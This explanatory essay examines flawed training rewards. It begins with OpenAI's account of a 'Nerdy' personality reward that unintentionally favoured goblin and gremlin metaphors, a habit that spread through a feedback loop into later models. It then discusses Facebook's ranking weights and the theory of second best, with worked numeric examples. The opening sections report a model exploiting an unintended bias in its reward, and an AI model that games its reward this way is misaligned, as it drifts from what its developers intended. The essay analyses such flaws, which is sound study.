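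OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models began to use metaphors about goblins, gremlins and other creatures more often. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers and "gremlin" 52% more common. The increase with GPT-5.4 was even larger, and OpenAI found that the creatures were concentrated in "Nerdy", one of the personalities users could choose. It was instructed to be playful and to avoid taking itself too seriously. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

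The instructions explained only part of this. OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare answers to the same tasks during reinforcement learning, some with creature words such as "goblin" and some without. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style stood out because it unintentionally favored creature words, giving higher scores to the answers that contained them in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked.

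Training applied this reward only when the model was using the Nerdy personality, but creature mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in answers without that personality. OpenAI attributes this to a feedback loop in which the reward made creature mentions more common in the model's answers, some of those answers became examples for further training, and training on them increased the mentions further. The company found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the examples used to train GPT-5.5.

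In March 2026 OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality. It also removed the reward from training and filtered examples with creature words out of its data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. It never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4.

OpenAI therefore used an offset for GPT-5.5 in Codex, an instruction not to mention goblins and similar creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant". The instruction appeared twice in the prompt, according to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*. OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex without the instruction, for users who want the goblin references. Going back to an earlier model, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, would have meant withdrawing a new release to fix a verbal tic.

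A model can keep a habit after training stops rewarding it. Suppose a model mentions a goblin in 20% of its answers, and the reward no longer depends on whether it does. Answers with goblins then score the same on average as answers without them, so the reward doesn't push the rate up or down. A KL penalty would lower the rate only if the reference model mentioned goblins less often, and it might not if it was trained on examples full of goblins.

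The feedback loop also weakens gradually after the reward is removed. As an invented example, suppose the reward doubles a model's rate of goblin mentions, and half of the next model's training examples come from that model while the other half contain no goblins. A model that starts at 4% finishes at 8%, so its successor starts at 4% again. If developers remove the reward, successive models start at 4%, 2%, 1% and so on. If they also filter out the examples that mention goblins, the next model can start at zero. OpenAI's post gives no goblin rates for a model trained entirely after the removal, so it is unclear how well the fix worked.

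The habit of mentioning goblins is about as easy to filter as a bad habit could be, because a text search finds the word. OpenAI still had to investigate which animals to include. Raccoons and pigeons were part of the habit, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate. Sycophantic answers would be harder to filter because no list of words would identify them as neatly.

### When the useful part goes too

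OpenAI removed the whole Nerdy reward, not just the goblin bonus. This also removed the part that encouraged the playful style it had wanted, but the loss was acceptable because few people used the Nerdy personality. Developers can't do the same with a reward model that supplies most of what a chatbot learns about good answers. Nor can they remove only the bonus for length, for example, because it has no separate weight to set to zero. Retraining can reduce such flaws, but the reward model that Baldo and colleagues retrained kept some of the flaws they had targeted.

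Facebook faced a similar choice about ranking as a whole. In a 2018 presentation published by Gizmodo, an employee wrote that people use Facebook less as soon as the company turns ranking off. The employee also argued that ranking harms friendships on the site because it hides posts by people with whom a user has little in common. Adding those people as friends then has almost no downside, and a larger, looser set of friends discourages personal posts. Colleagues disagreed in the comments. If the employee was right, turning ranking off would remove the harm but also make people use Facebook less.

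Setting the anger weight to zero discards some information, because an angry reaction can mean that a user dislikes a post. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, had encouraged people to use it that way. In 2021 a spokesperson told the Post that Facebook was working to reduce the distribution of content that creates negative experiences, including content with a disproportionate number of angry reactions.

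### The theory of second best

Removing a term can also do harm when that term has been offsetting a different problem. Economists have studied this possibility since Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster published "The General Theory of Second Best" in 1956. When the best outcome requires several conditions to hold at once and one of them can't, meeting all the others is generally no longer the best option. *A Note on the Origins of The General Theory of Second Best* (Gradoz, 2025) traces the history of the 1956 article.

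A common example is a monopoly that pollutes. It produces less than competing firms would in order to keep its prices high, which also limits its pollution. If the government breaks up the monopoly but does nothing about pollution, output and pollution both rise, and people may end up worse off.

The same thing can happen with two terms in an objective. Suppose an answer of L hundred words has a true quality of 8L − L², which is highest at 400 words, where it equals 16. The reward model adds an unwanted bonus of 4 points per hundred words. The developers also have an old rule, meant to save computing costs, that subtracts 3 points per hundred words. Training then maximises

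8L − L² + 4L − 3L = 9L − L²,

which is highest at L = 4.5, or 450 words. More generally, the favoured length is (8 + bonus − charge)/2.

| Bonus per 100 words | Charge per 100 words | Favoured length | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 450 words | 15.75 |
| 4 | 0 | 600 words | 12 |
| 0 | 3 | 250 words | 13.75 |
| 0 | 0 | 400 words | 16 |
| 4 | 4 | 400 words | 16 |

Deleting only the charge would lower quality from 15.75 to 12, though a developer might reasonably decide to do so because the charge has nothing to do with quality. Deleting only the bonus would also lower quality, to 13.75, because the charge would then have nothing to offset. Deleting both gives the ideal result. But if the bonus is part of a reward model and can't be removed, the best choice is to keep the charge and raise it to 4.

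An offset left in place after the unwanted term is removed can cause trouble in practice too. Suppose Facebook's software wrongly flags a harmless post and halves its score. When angry reactions counted for 5 points, the demotions at least removed unearned points from some other posts. Once angry reactions count for zero, the demotions have fewer unearned points to remove, but the mistaken one does as much damage as before.

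In the table, a charge of 4 restores the ideal because the bonus is the same for every answer. Suppose instead that the bonus is 2 points per hundred words on half of the questions and 6 on the other half, and the developers have to use one charge for all of them. With no charge, quality is 15 on the first half and 7 on the second, an average of 11. The best single charge is 4, which makes answers 100 words too short on the first half and 100 words too long on the second, with a quality of 15 on both. This is a second best, better than the average of 11 with no charge but worse than the 16 that removing the bonus would give.

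*The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think* (Wiens, 2020) separates the theorem's mathematics from its economic interpretation and applies it to moral and political principles. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz describes the general setting as a list of features and a measure of how desirable each combination is. He asks whether the theorem proves that people shouldn't get as close to an ideal as they can. The answer seems to depend on what counts as close. With the bonus stuck at 4, deleting the charge reduces the distortions in the objective from two to one, but it moves the length of the answers further from 400 words.

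Removing one distortion makes things worse only if the two also interact. Here the bonus and the charge push length in opposite directions, so each reduces the damage from the other. If the second distortion had been a reward for exclamation marks, and the damage from the two added up, removing either one would have helped. *Welfare Economics and Second-Best Theory* states the theorem cautiously, saying that when there are two or more violations, removing one is not guaranteed to help, and adding another might. It also criticises the theory as an exercise in filling "imaginary economic boxes".

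Setting a good offset requires some knowledge of the distortion it is meant to counter. In the example with a bonus of 4, any charge between 0 and 8 is better than none, so a rough estimate will do. A charge of 9 shortens answers to 150 words and lowers their quality to 9.75, compared with 12 with no charge. The right charge can also change when the reward model is retrained. If the new model has a bonus of only 1, keeping the charge at 4 gives a quality of 13.75, while removing it gives 15.75.

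The case for an offset also depends on the other distortion having to stay, and developers can be wrong about that. Facebook spent years reducing the anger weight in steps and demoting posts that benefited from it. When it set the weight to zero, it found no loss of activity in its own data.
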